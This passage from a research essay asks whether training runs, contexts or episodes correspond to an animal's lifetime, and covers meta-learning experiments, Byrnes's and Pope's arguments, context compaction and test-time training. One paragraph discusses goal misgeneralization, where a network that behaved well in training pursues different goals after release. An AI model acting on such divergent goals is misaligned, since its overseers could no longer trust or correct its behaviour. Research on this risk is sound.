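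Ku and colleagues tested the comparison by varying how fast the right answers changed during training and how reliable the prompt was. In one task, each of 1,623 characters had a label of 0 or 1 that could flip from one training step to the next. The prompt contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the character the model had to label, but its label was sometimes wrong. To find out what a trained model relied on, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted the current labels.

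Models relied on the prompt when labels flipped often and the prompt was reliable, but they generally relied on their weights when labels were almost permanent. As long as each label had more than a 2.5% chance of flipping per step, the reliability of the prompt mattered most. If all characters were equally likely, each came up as the question about once every 13 steps, so at a 2.5% chance its label would change after about three appearances. That is probably too soon for small weight updates to store the label. With the context as the lifetime, this supports the premise that an outer loop can't keep up with fast change.

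A second task used sine waves, and is harder to interpret. Each prompt showed ten points from a wave whose height and position changed between training steps by the rule

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

where θₜ describes the current wave, θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw and α is the stability. Models used the prompt less as α rose. But the rule also makes the waves more alike. After many steps, their variance is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of the fresh draws, or one ninth when α is 0.8. A model could manage without the prompt because the waves hardly differed, even if they changed too fast for the weights to follow. The character task avoids this problem, because on average half the labels are 0 however slowly they change.

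When the character labels never changed and the prompt was always right, models still relied strongly on the prompt at the end of training, which fits poorly with the comparison with biology. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may carry almost no disadvantage, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard. Training may also have been too short for in-context learning to fade. Ku and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, while Singh and colleagues saw it fade only after more than 500,000, though with a different network and longer prompts.

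The order of the strategies could also reverse. With only 100 characters, nearly permanent labels and a reliable prompt, models first relied on their weights and later came to rely on the prompt. Ku and colleagues explain this by saying that a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, then moves to the better one. A hundred labels are easy to memorise, but with 1,623 it is easier to learn to copy from the prompt. The animal argument concerns only the strategy that is best in the long run, so it can't predict what a network will do if training stops before the network reaches that strategy.

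### When the model writes the text itself

After pretraining, developers often train a language model by reward. The model writes a response one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its context. A person, another model or an automatic test then scores the response, and the score is the reward.

The context is now the unit that is scored, like the task blocks of Duan and colleagues. An early token can be useful even if it adds nothing to the score by itself, because it can change what the model has to work with later. Suppose a model has to repair a computer program and can run it. Running the program repairs nothing, but the error message may show where the fault is. If the final score depends on the repair, training can reward the model for running the program first.

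How far ahead a model learns to plan depends on what the trainers score. Suppose that a user's request has two equally likely meanings. If the trainers score only the first reply, a guess earns 1 point half the time, while a clarifying question earns nothing. If they score the outcome of the whole conversation, asking and then answering correctly earns 1 point every time, while a guess that ends the conversation still earns ½ on average. Both conversations could fit in the same context window, but the lifetime is longer than one reply only when the trainers score the whole conversation.

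Exploring can also put a model at a disadvantage, as it can an animal. A model that can run only one command, or that loses points for long answers, may do better with a stock response than by trying to find out more. The argument from animals therefore predicts that reward training will favour adaptation when tasks differ in ways the model can discover and it has enough of the context left to use what it finds. None of the experiments in this section tests that prediction, because they all trained models to predict answers that were already in the data.

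A test would also have to account for what the model learned before reward training. Duan and colleagues' agents could not adapt before reward training, but a pretrained language model can already learn from its context and imitate people who explore. If it adapts well after reward training, the reward may have created the ability or only made the model use it more often. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the model on the same tasks before and after reward training.

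## What does the argument predict if a lifetime is a whole training run?

In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model of the prefrontal cortex, training a network's weights corresponds to changing the synapses of a living animal. If that holds for machines in general, a whole training run corresponds to a lifetime. Gradient descent is then the inner loop, the weights store the equivalent of what an animal learns, and something outside the run must play the role of evolution.

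### The genome as code

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, sets out this version of the comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) His example is an agent that learns to play the video game *Pac-Man*:

| In people | In the *Pac-Man* agent |
|---|---|
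| The genome | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning during life | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table leaves out evolution because engineers fill that role, and they write the code deliberately. One commenter suggested adding a row that matches genomes competing over millions of generations with code libraries competing over thousands of days. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) similarly say in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that the counterpart of evolution in machine learning is mostly ordinary research, in which teams publish results and share code.

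The comparison depends on how much of an adult's mind comes from learning. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns from experience during life and one that steers it, partly by calculating rewards. Byrnes argues that the genome can't contain much knowledge about the world, because it holds less than a gigabyte and the neocortex alone has over 100 trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome described synapses, it would have about one bit for every 12,500 of them. He later acknowledged that counting synapses doesn't measure how much information a brain stores, but he still thinks the conclusion is right.

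Byrnes objects to a specific comparison with evolution, one that predicts three things about AGI: an automatic search will find an inner algorithm; the search will do most of the design work, so nobody will understand the result; and the inner algorithm will then be able to think without the search running. People meet the third condition, since they can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes finds any two of these predictions plausible together but doubts that all three will hold for AGI.

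One of his reasons is that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. Automatic search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks but rests on a few simple principles.

A commenter objected that gradient descent had already found a learning algorithm, because GPT-3, an early large language model, can read an article and then answer questions about it. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in some sense, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Still, Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned new labels from their context by a method that nobody wrote. The historical pattern is therefore weaker than Byrnes suggests, at least for learning in activations.

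### The five cases

Byrnes then asks how a system comes to understand the world. By this he means building up a web of concepts and adding to it without limit, as a student does over years. He distinguishes five ways in which an outer and an inner algorithm could share the work:

| Case | Where the understanding comes from | What happens between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both algorithms working together | The outer algorithm edits the inner one all the time |
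| 2 | The inner algorithm, from nothing | Each edit restarts the learning |
| 3 | The inner algorithm, from nothing | Most edits preserve what it has learned |
| 4 | People supply a base and the inner algorithm extends it | People design how the system stores knowledge |
| 5 | The outer algorithm supplies a base and the inner one extends it | The outer algorithm shapes both the knowledge and the way of learning |

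Byrnes considers Case 1 the most likely. It follows the table of genome and code, except that the system keeps changing its weights after release. If the system spends ten minutes on a question, what it learns in the first five may be essential for the next five. Byrnes compares a person who couldn't learn this way to an amnesiac.

Human evolution belongs in Case 2, where each life starts without knowledge and runs to adulthood before selection acts. This is the only case that fits the four roles of a lifetime without adjustment. Byrnes objects that each life would take too long. He guesses that an early version of such an algorithm would need at least weeks or months to develop common sense, and possibly more than a year. Programmers would study each result, form theories about what went wrong and change the code themselves, rather than wait for the next result and let an automatic search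 act on it.

Case 3 avoids starting over. But to preserve knowledge while changing the learning algorithm, the programmers need to know where the knowledge is, so Byrnes thinks they would have to design a separate store for it. A commenter replied that an evolutionary search could discover which pieces of a learned brain to copy into the next generation. If so, the argument from animals would be somewhat weaker, because offspring would inherit knowledge their parents had acquired during life. Case 4 also leaves most of the design to people, since they build the starting knowledge.

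Language models come closest to Case 5, which Byrnes calls the weakest part of his argument. He has two doubts about it. The first is that a system rewarded in training for answering questions about a biology textbook can succeed either by learning from the book when it sees it or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows, the less it gains from learning. The second is that gradient descent can already build up knowledge in the weights, and it would have to create another, quite different process that does so in the activations.

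Chan and colleagues later measured the trade-off described in the first doubt, using handwritten characters. But one of their models both memorized the most common characters and learned from its context, so knowing a lot at the start reduces the pressure to learn without removing it. The experiment is weaker evidence on the second doubt, because learning a label from context is far easier than learning biology from a book.

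### What a million lives would cost

Some arithmetic shows how serious the objection to Case 2 is. In a later essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes discusses an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who assumes a person takes 30 years to reach adulthood. That is about a billion seconds. A million such lives would contain 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 30 million years of experience.

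Cotra's median estimate is that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so one life takes about 10²⁴ operations and a million lives take 10³⁰. She put the price of the computation for one life at about $10 million in 2019, so a million lives would have cost $10 trillion.

Time is as much of a problem as money. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, took 14 days and about 10²³ operations to train. At the same speed, one simulated upbringing would take 140 days. A thousand generations would then take about 383 years, even if all members of each generation ran at once.

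A million lives is a realistic number for an evolutionary search. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions, since for the outer loop "a whole life cycle is just one data point". Miconi's simulation used about a million, with 1,000 networks in each of 1,000 generations. But each life lasted only 400 simulated seconds, so together they came to less than 13 years of experience. The experiment took about ten hours on one graphics processor. The amount of computation required is therefore an argument against evolving minds that need a human upbringing, and much less of one against outer loops in general.

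The estimates for human-like minds are also very uncertain. Byrnes suspects that 30 years is too long, because the cleverest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults. He also expects a well-designed program to need much less computation than a simulation of neurons. If both guesses are right, the total could be much lower, although each life would still have to end before the outer loop could use its result.

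Long lives also limit how much information the outer loop can gain. Choosing the better of two runs provides at most one bit, and choosing the best of a thousand provides about ten. A commenter on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* pointed to a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an automatic search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that learns from reward prediction errors. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only the formula for the error. By his calculation, the formula contained at most 104 bits, and the program around it would need thousands of lines of human-written code.

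At one bit per 140-day comparison, finding 104 bits would take about 40 years. Running a thousand lives at a time could cut this to just over four years, but each round would cost $10 billion at Cotra's price. Gradients would give the outer loop more information from each life, since they show how to adjust every setting. But they have to be propagated back through the whole life, which Miconi judged unfeasible for lives of 20,000 steps.

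### Pope's argument about discarded learning

Quintin Pope raises another objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. The title refers to the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly jump during training, as humanity's did when learning and technology overtook genetic change. Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

In most species, death erases what each generation has learned. People began to pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would progress about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, abilities grew suddenly because a huge amount of learning had been lost at death until then.

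Each update in gradient descent starts from the weights that the last one left, so learning isn't wasted in this way during a run. Developers also put most of their computation into a single long run, whereas an evolutionary search would divide it among millions of short ones. Developers therefore have little to gain from a new way to pass on what earlier learners knew.

Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, so some learning is lost between runs. But training each leading model takes several times more computation than training the one before. If every run were ten times as large as the last, all the earlier runs together would have used only about 11% as much computation as the newest. Recovering everything that was lost between runs would therefore produce far less than a 100,000-fold acceleration.

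One commenter replied that humans seem to have gone through at least two jumps, and that the second came when enough modern people lived together. If so, the cause may be a general feature of intelligence. One could also reply that Pope chose a unit that suits his conclusion. If a lifetime is a context window, a language model loses what it learned in each context when that context ends, much as an animal does when it dies. Pope's argument about waste therefore applies to learning in the weights but not in the activations.

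Pope uses the same comparison to challenge a well-known example of goals going wrong. Hubinger and colleagues noted that people sometimes decide not to have children, although evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. No ancient human moved into the modern world. Modern people started with similar genes and learned in different surroundings, so Pope describes them as a new training run on different data. If a lifetime is a training run, the example shows what happens when engineers reuse old code on new data, rather than how a network that behaved well in training can behave differently in a new situation after its release.

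A critic can accept this and still worry about the finished network. Many different goals may lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, and gradient descent could produce any of them. This worry doesn't depend on the human example, because the problem can arise with only one level of learning. Pope argues that the human example can't serve as evidence for it.

### What change would favour

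If a lifetime is a whole training run, the argument from animals predicts that engineers who keep the training code that works best will do better with code that learns when the problem differs from run to run but stays the same within each run. They could write the solution into the program and leave out the training if every run faced the same problem. The same code can train one transformer to predict English words and another to predict the pixels of an image, whereas a program made of English grammar rules would be useless for images.

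This prediction agrees with practice, but practice is a poor test of the argument. Grimmer points out that engineers choose the learning rule by hand, so ordinary training starts with a general-purpose learner. No selection process favoured that learner over one with more built-in knowledge, so the success of neural networks can't show that varied conditions favoured learning.

If conditions change during the run, engineers should prefer a learning rule that can follow the change. A small calculation shows what this involves. A program estimates a hidden value from noisy measurements, each of which moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The learning rate α sets how far. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The hidden value either stays the same or drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. After a long time, the program's average squared error is:

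| Learning rate α | Error if the value is steady | Error if the value drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

An engineer who compared these three programs would choose a rate of 0.01 for steady conditions and 0.1 for drifting ones. Drifting conditions led to the selection of a better learner, but none of the programs plans or even chooses an action.

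So if a lifetime is a whole training run, changes in the task are not in themselves a reason to expect a planner in the weights. Gradient descent may still produce one if the task rewards planning, just as a person can learn to think several moves ahead at chess. But the planner would then be there because of what the task rewards, as with Mugan and MacIver's prey on patchy ground, whether or not the task ever changed.

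Engineers could also put the planner in the code. Byrnes expects people to design a learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and uses it to act with foresight. He doubts that a network would do as well if it had to invent the method itself. A recurrent network that works mainly by multiplying matrices could imitate a search through possible moves, but Byrnes thinks it might run many orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary search program. A commenter expected a slowdown of much less than ten times for almost any useful algorithm, but neither of them measured it.

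Byrnes doesn't find his version of the comparison reassuring, because a learning system that people designed could still acquire goals that differ from the ones its rewards were supposed to teach. He considers this problem different from the one in the evolutionary story, but no easier.

### How well a run fits the four roles

A training run fits the first two roles of a lifetime with little difficulty. The code stays nearly fixed while the weights adapt, although engineers can intervene during a run and may rescue one that is going badly.

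The third role requires the adaptation to disappear at the end of the run, but developers train a model to get its final weights. They keep and copy these weights and sell access to them. The next model usually starts with new random weights, so it doesn't inherit the old ones. Some of the old learning may still reach it, because developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which Pope compares to culture.

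The fourth role requires success over the whole run to decide what the next run inherits. Developers learn from their results, but they compare very few full-length runs. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes suggests that one or two such runs might be enough to produce a transformative system, and he believes that GPT-3 had only one. Engineers chose GPT-3's settings from smaller experiments. Pope notes that OpenAI also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

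Selecting a design on short runs can give the wrong answer for long ones. In the beetle calculation, an inherited preference that was usually right could be better for a short life but not for a longer one. Similarly, a developer who tested only short runs might choose code with too many built-in assumptions. Engineers can allow for this by measuring how results change with run length and extrapolating. Natural selection can't extrapolate, but this doesn't matter because it acts on every animal over its actual life.

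### Outer loops around learning

Dupoux and colleagues propose replacing the engineers with an automatic outer loop, in which a set of numbers φ corresponds to the genome. φ specifies the starting state of three components: one that learns by observation, one that learns by action, and a controller that sets when each of them learns and from what. The first two change during life, while the controller stays fixed. At the end of the life, a fitness score determines how to change φ.

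This design fills all four roles. The researchers also suggest making the environments more varied and unpredictable from one generation to the next, so that the three components can develop together. In effect, they propose using the argument from animals as an engineering method. They have not built the system, and they think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away.

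Grimmer proposes a similar outer loop for studying the human mind, and the proposal shows why the scoring of a life matters. Suppose that a young animal risks death every time it fails at something. Its chance of surviving childhood is the product of its chances at each step, so the logarithm of that chance is a sum:

log F = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

Here F is the chance of surviving childhood and pₙ is the chance of surviving step n. Grimmer shows that this formula matches the score used in MAML++, a version of MAML that counts performance throughout learning instead of only at the end, as the original does.

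The two scores can favour different learners. Suppose childhood has three stages. A cautious animal has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, so it has a 73% chance of reaching adulthood. An animal that learns slowly but ends up more capable has a 50% chance of surviving the first stage and a 99% chance of surviving each of the other two, so it has a 49% chance of reaching adulthood. Natural selection would favour the cautious animal, but an engineer who looked only at the final stage would prefer the slow learner.

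Animals are therefore under pressure to be competent early, which may favour inherited knowledge as well as fast learning. Ordinary training does not select for early competence if developers judge only the final weights. An outer loop that otherwise copied evolution could still produce a different kind of learner if it scored only performance at the end of each life.

Miconi's small networks are useful here because an outer loop did shape how they learned. To find out whether the networks needed to change their connections during life, Miconi repeated the experiment with those changes switched off. The networks could still hold information in their activity, and evolution could still adjust their innate connections, but they learned neither the tasks they evolved on nor the new one.

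Evolution had made some connections more plastic and others almost hard-coded. The plasticity of each connection began at 0.5, and in a typical run the final values ranged from 0.004 to 0.91, with a median of 0.41.

This supports the claim that an outer loop can favour learning when tasks differ between lives. The networks were small and had many tasks to learn, so this is not evidence that learning in the activations is always too weak. They could also do their tasks without comparing the consequences of different actions, so it is not evidence about planning.

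### Pretraining as a mixture of evolution and learning

As Dupoux and colleagues emphasise, a network usually begins with random connections, but no animal does. Some people therefore place pretraining between evolution and individual learning. Pretraining gives a language model both what an animal would inherit and what an animal would learn.

The amount of text involved makes this plausible. Grimmer imagines a line of parents and children going back 100,000 years, each taking in about 20,000 words a day, for a total of 730 billion words. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and newer models often train on trillions. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 100 million in less than 14 years. Pretraining is therefore closer in scale to the whole line of ancestors than to one childhood.

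But an ancestor's conversations affect the genome only through how many children that person has, whereas every token in the training text can directly change a model's weights. So we can't tell by comparing numbers of words whether what a model learns resembles an instinct or a memory.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that training determines the large-scale organisation of a network, much as evolution determined that of the brain. For example, training may turn the first few layers into a visual system and another part into a language system. On this view, evolution is a good comparison for early gradient descent, even if later learning is more like an individual's.

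This comparison is hard to apply because nothing in a training run marks the end of the part that corresponds to evolution. The same procedure changes the same weights throughout, and no point in the run corresponds to the birth of an animal with a fixed inheritance. The end of pretraining would be a natural place to draw the line, because developers often adapt separate copies of the same pretrained weights to different uses (*fine-tuning*). The pretrained weights would then correspond to a genome, and each fine-tuned copy to an individual.

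This arrangement fills the first three roles if we treat the original weights as fixed and each copy as temporary. It usually lacks the fourth because in ordinary pretraining, unlike in MAML, the success of the copies doesn't change the weights they started from. Dupoux and colleagues warn that fine-tuning is not guaranteed to work, because developers did not build the system primarily to be adaptable.

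Pretraining can therefore provide what evolution provides without selecting for the same things. A pretrained model may be easy to adapt because it has learned many useful concepts from varied text. But the argument from animals would predict adaptability only if training rewarded models for how well their descendants learned.

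## What happens when episodes, contexts and weight updates do not line up?

An agent in training has episodes, a memory of limited length and a training run, and its environment changes on a separate timescale. The predictions that follow from the argument from animals depend on how these lengths compare. The combinations are easy to work out in an invented maze.

### A maze with a movable door

A recurrent agent has to cross a maze. Two doorways, left and right, stand near the start, and a long corridor lies beyond them. Only one doorway is open at a time. Each crossing takes 25 steps, after which the agent returns to the start with its memory intact, so it crosses four times in a 100-step episode. It scores a point each time it tries the open doorway first. A coin toss picks the open doorway at each reset, so the same one sometimes stays open.

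The agent can't see from the start which doorway is open. Its hidden state lasts for one episode. Training lasts a million episodes, or 100 million steps, and the algorithm updates the weights 1,000 times, once after every 1,000 episodes.

Suppose first that the door moves every 50 steps. The agent has to guess on its first and third crossings, but on the second and fourth it can go back to the doorway that was open last time, so it averages 3 points. The weights can't encode the door's current position, because the episodes behind a single update contain 2,000 door positions, about half of them on the left, and on average the gradient favours neither side. But in those episodes, the doorway that was open on one crossing is open on the next five times out of six. Training can store that pattern in the weights, while the hidden state keeps track of where the door is now.

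If the door moves once per episode, the agent guesses only on its first crossing and averages 3.5 points. If it moves every 10 million steps, it stays put for 100,000 episodes, or 100 updates. That is long enough for training to build a preference for the open doorway into the weights, and the agent then scores 4 points until the door moves again. The agent could also track this door in its hidden state, but that starts blank in every episode, so the agent would lose an average of half a point per episode by guessing. If the door never moves, training has to build its position into the weights only once.

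The table gives the average points per episode for a well-trained agent, and the part of the agent that follows the door.

| Door moves | Hidden door, memory of a whole episode | Hidden door, memory of 20 steps | Visible door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 3 (activations) | 2 (neither) | 4 (no memory needed) |
| Every episode | 3.5 (activations) | 2 (neither) | 4 (no memory needed) |
| Every 10 million steps | Almost 4 (weights) | Almost 4 (weights) | 4 (no memory needed) |
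| Never | 4 (weights, learned once) | 4 (weights, learned once) | 4 (no memory needed) |

When the door is visible, the agent can head for whichever doorway looks open. This fixed reaction works however often the door moves, so even very fast change creates no training pressure to learn.

A context of only 20 steps has the opposite effect. The agent finds out which doorway is open in the first few steps of a crossing and doesn't choose again until more than 20 steps later, when that information has dropped out of its context. The fast doors then change too quickly for the weights to track and too slowly for the activations to track. The agent could get round this by walking along the left-hand wall of the corridor whenever the left doorway had been open. It could then work out which way to go from its own recent positions, and training could reward this behavior because the score covers the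 whole episode.

The three mappings describe this training differently:

- **Episode.** The door that moves every episode is the ideal case for learning, because lives differ but each is steady. The slow door stays the same for 100,000 lives, which favours an inherited preference.
- **Context of 20 steps.** Both fast doors differ between lives, though not between every life and the next. But each life contains at most one choice, so learning is as useless as it would be to a beetle that eats a single meal.
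- **Training run.** The fast doors move a million times or more in one life, and the weights can't follow them. The slow door moves nine times, and they can. Whether engineers need code that learns at all depends on whether the door will be somewhere else in the next run.

These descriptions are compatible. The right unit is an episode or a context for predicting activations, and a training run for predicting weights.

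### The timescale rule

The maze suggests that training favours adaptation in the part of a system that updates faster than the surroundings change and keeps its state long enough to use what it has learned.

Biologists have found something similar. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, modelled how the timescale and predictability of change affect the way organisms adapt. Virtual organisms that could adjust their insulation back and forth during life did better when temperature changes were highly predictable, even if rapid, according to NC State's *Environmental tipping points key to predicting extinctions* (2014). *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* describes a later simulation, using a scale on which lower numbers mean faster change. When the environment was predictable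 enough, some kind of flexibility consistently evolved below 100, but the reversible kind evolved only at 10 or less. The benefit of flexibility also depends on how much and how quickly an organism can change, according to *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms*.

However, the rule describes where adaptation would be useful, and training doesn't always produce it there.

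Slow change can also make memory useful. Just after the slow door has switched sides, the weights still send the agent to the closed doorway. An agent without memory then scores nothing, while one that remembers its first failure scores 3 points. Only about half of the nine moves change the door's position, so if the weights need ten updates to catch up each time, memory would help during roughly 45 of the 1,000 updates. That may be too few for training to produce memory. A run 100 times as long would contain about 5,000 such updates, which might be enough. So whether training produces memory depends on how many times a slow change recurs, as well as on its speed.

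The size of each change matters too. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity under rapid and slow temperature fluctuations* describes populations that lived through temperature swings lasting several generations. Half of the populations adapted to the warm extreme and the rest to a less extreme temperature, although theory predicted that they would evolve to track the temperature as it changed. The swings may have been too large for genetic change to keep up.

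Some kinds of adaptation are also easier to acquire than others, which affects what a network learns first. Ku and colleagues estimated this difficulty by summing a model's loss over a whole training run, in conditions that strongly favoured relying on either its weights or its prompt. Learning to use the prompt was easier for handwritten characters, but for sine waves, learning one wave in the weights was easier than learning to fit a new wave from each prompt.

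### When the weights stop following

Weight updates may also fail to track a change that is slow enough for them, because networks can get worse at learning as training goes on, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) introduced a test that closely resembles the slow door. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps training a simulated robot called Ant while the friction of the ground changes every 10 million steps.

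*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies PPO's performance eventually collapsed, and collapsed sooner under changing conditions. Repeating the same tasks doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent lost its ability to learn while playing the same sequence of Atari games repeatedly.

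Grieco and colleagues trace part of the problem to how PPO explores. In their setting, the agent draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on the action its network outputs, and the curve's width, σ, can shrink during training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient then grows roughly as 1/σ and the curvature of the loss as 1/σ². If the curve narrows to a tenth of its width, the gradient becomes about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large, so steps that were once safe could overshoot. They also say that researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity in general.

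Keeping a network able to learn is only a partial remedy, because the network must also retain what it has already learned. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested agents in a four-room virtual world that replaced some of their actions with random ones, at a rate that kept changing. Methods designed mainly to preserve the ability to learn did worse there than methods that also consolidated earlier learning.

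### Tasks that run past one context

Language models increasingly work on tasks that don't fit into one context window. A model repairing a large program may read files, run tests and collect error messages until the window is nearly full. One solution is *context compaction*, in which the model writes a summary, the software removes most of the earlier text, and the model continues from the summary.

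*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) included summarization in reward training. One of the models had a context window of 64,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the software prompted the model to write a summary. The model then continued with its standing instructions, the summary, and its last two actions and their results. It could do this up to three times, so a task could use the equivalent of four windows. At the end, the model received a single reward based on whether its solution was correct, and that reward applied to everything it had written, including the summaries.

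The lifetime here is the whole task. The weights stay fixed until the task ends, while the activations and summaries adapt during it and then disappear. The reward depends on the final result. A context window is only one stage of this lifetime, because the summary carries information into the next window, much as the agent in the maze could carry information forward by keeping to the left-hand wall.

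But the early stages have a weaker link to the reward. PPO reduces the credit it gives to a token according to how long before the reward the model wrote it. If the algorithm handled each window separately, it would treat the reward as if it came at the end of every window, and would give the early ones too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the credit for each part by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later parts, and γλ is slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.9999, a part followed by 10,000 tokens would keep about 37% of its credit. How strongly success over the whole lifetime shapes early behaviour is therefore partly a choice of the trainers.

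The quality of the summaries makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept the same model for the programming work and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on a set of software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Reward training with compaction raised another model's success rate on such repairs from 59.8% to 66.4%, though this gain reflects everything the model learned from the rewards, not just better summaries. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger model, have since used the method in its training.

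The software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, in a similar way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe a task in which Composer had to get the game *Doom* running on an unusual emulator. Composer worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. The summary included the fact that the emulator's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, didn't use the standard Linux numbers. Under the timescale rule, this kind of fact belongs in a summary. It concerned one task, so there was no reason to store it in the weights, but the model needed it for longer than a single window.

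Cursor reports that, compared with a carefully written summarising prompt, the trained summaries halved the errors caused by compaction and used about a fifth as many tokens. The company made these measurements itself, on its own set of tasks.

A reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which summary helped. *RECAP* (2026) adds a more direct reward, which is higher when the model acts after compaction much as it would have with the full text. This reward measures how well the summary preserves the model's behaviour, so a summary that kept the model continuing with a mistaken approach would score well on this reward alone.

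If an agent keeps notes after a task ends, the unit that corresponds to a lifetime changes again. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) distinguishes the working memory an agent uses within one task from memory that persists across conversations. In the maze, a note kept from one episode to the next would let the agent track the slow door with a single guess each time the door moved, without changing its weights.

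Training would not necessarily teach an agent to leave such notes. Suppose writing a note lowers the agent's score by one point in the current task and raises it by one point in each of the next fifty. If the trainers score each task separately, training penalizes the agent for writing the note and gives it no credit for the later gains. To reward note-taking properly, they would have to score the whole series of tasks that share the notes. That series would then be the lifetime, like the blocks of episodes that Duan and colleagues used.

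### Weights that change while the model reads

A model can also store what it reads in its weights. This is called *test-time training*, because the weights keep changing while the model is in use. In the version described in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts each token of the text it is given. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient-descent step to reduce its average loss on that batch. The step changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network. The rest stay fixed, including extra layers that protect what the model learned in pretraining.

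An outer loop trains the starting weights. For each training text, the model adjusts its weights as it reads, and the outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss measured along the way. This is much like MAML, except that the inner loop runs through a single text. In a small demonstration on a network with no other memory, adjusting the weights during reading helped only slightly if earlier training had ignored those adjustments. When the outer loop took them into account, the network did almost as well as one that could look back at the whole text.

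The lifetime is therefore the text, or the part of it that fits into one training sequence. The model inherits the starting weights and the frozen layers. The adjustable weights and the activations change as it reads, and are reset before an unrelated document. The outer loop scores the average loss over the sequence. So the weights as a whole don't belong to either loop, which was also true of Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals.

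Tandon and colleagues' design also illustrates both halves of the timescale rule. Between adjustments, the weights contain nothing about the newest text, which may be up to 1,000 tokens long. The model can still access this text through a window covering the last 8,000 tokens. Without the window, predictions got steadily worse within each batch until the next adjustment. Text enters the window at once and soon drops out of it, but by then the weights have been adjusted to that text, and they keep what they learned until the end of the full text.

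The adjusted weights seem to store general features of a text but few of its details. In one test, models had to repeat a passkey hidden in a long text. With 128,000 tokens of text, an ordinary transformer that could attend to the whole text succeeded 99% of the time, while the model with test-time training succeeded only 6% of the time. Its 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a text, so it probably found the passkey only when the passkey was inside the window. Yet at the same length, the largest version of this model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted ordinary text slightly better than the transformer did. So a part that updates at the right speed may still be unable to store the particular fact that the task requires.

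Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend the idea to many speeds. They describe an ordinary trained transformer as a system with two extremes, in which the part that looks back over the context responds to every token and the weights never change. They propose adding layers that update at rates in between. The faster layers adapt quickly but hold information briefly, and the slower ones keep it longer. The brain also learns at several speeds, as in the three loops around the prefrontal cortex. A system like this has no single lifetime, because each layer adapts over its own stretch of time and stays roughly fixed while faster layers adapt.

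### Models that learn after release

Cursor also updates Composer's weights after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

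During a conversation, the model's weights still normally stay fixed, and it adapts through its context, which ends when the conversation does. But the company often scores something shorter than a conversation. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and part of the reward depends on the edits themselves. So the best candidate for a lifetime is the stretch of work from which the company calculates a reward, which may be only part of a conversation.

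A whole training run corresponds even less well to a lifetime here than in ordinary training, because each version starts from the weights of the last one and the run has no planned end.

By the timescale rule, the weights should follow changes that last much longer than five hours and affect many users. If programmers switch to a new version of a popular library, the weights can be updated more than 30 times in the first week. If one user renames a file in the afternoon, the model has to keep track of the new name through its context, because the change is too brief for the weights to follow and doesn't affect other users.

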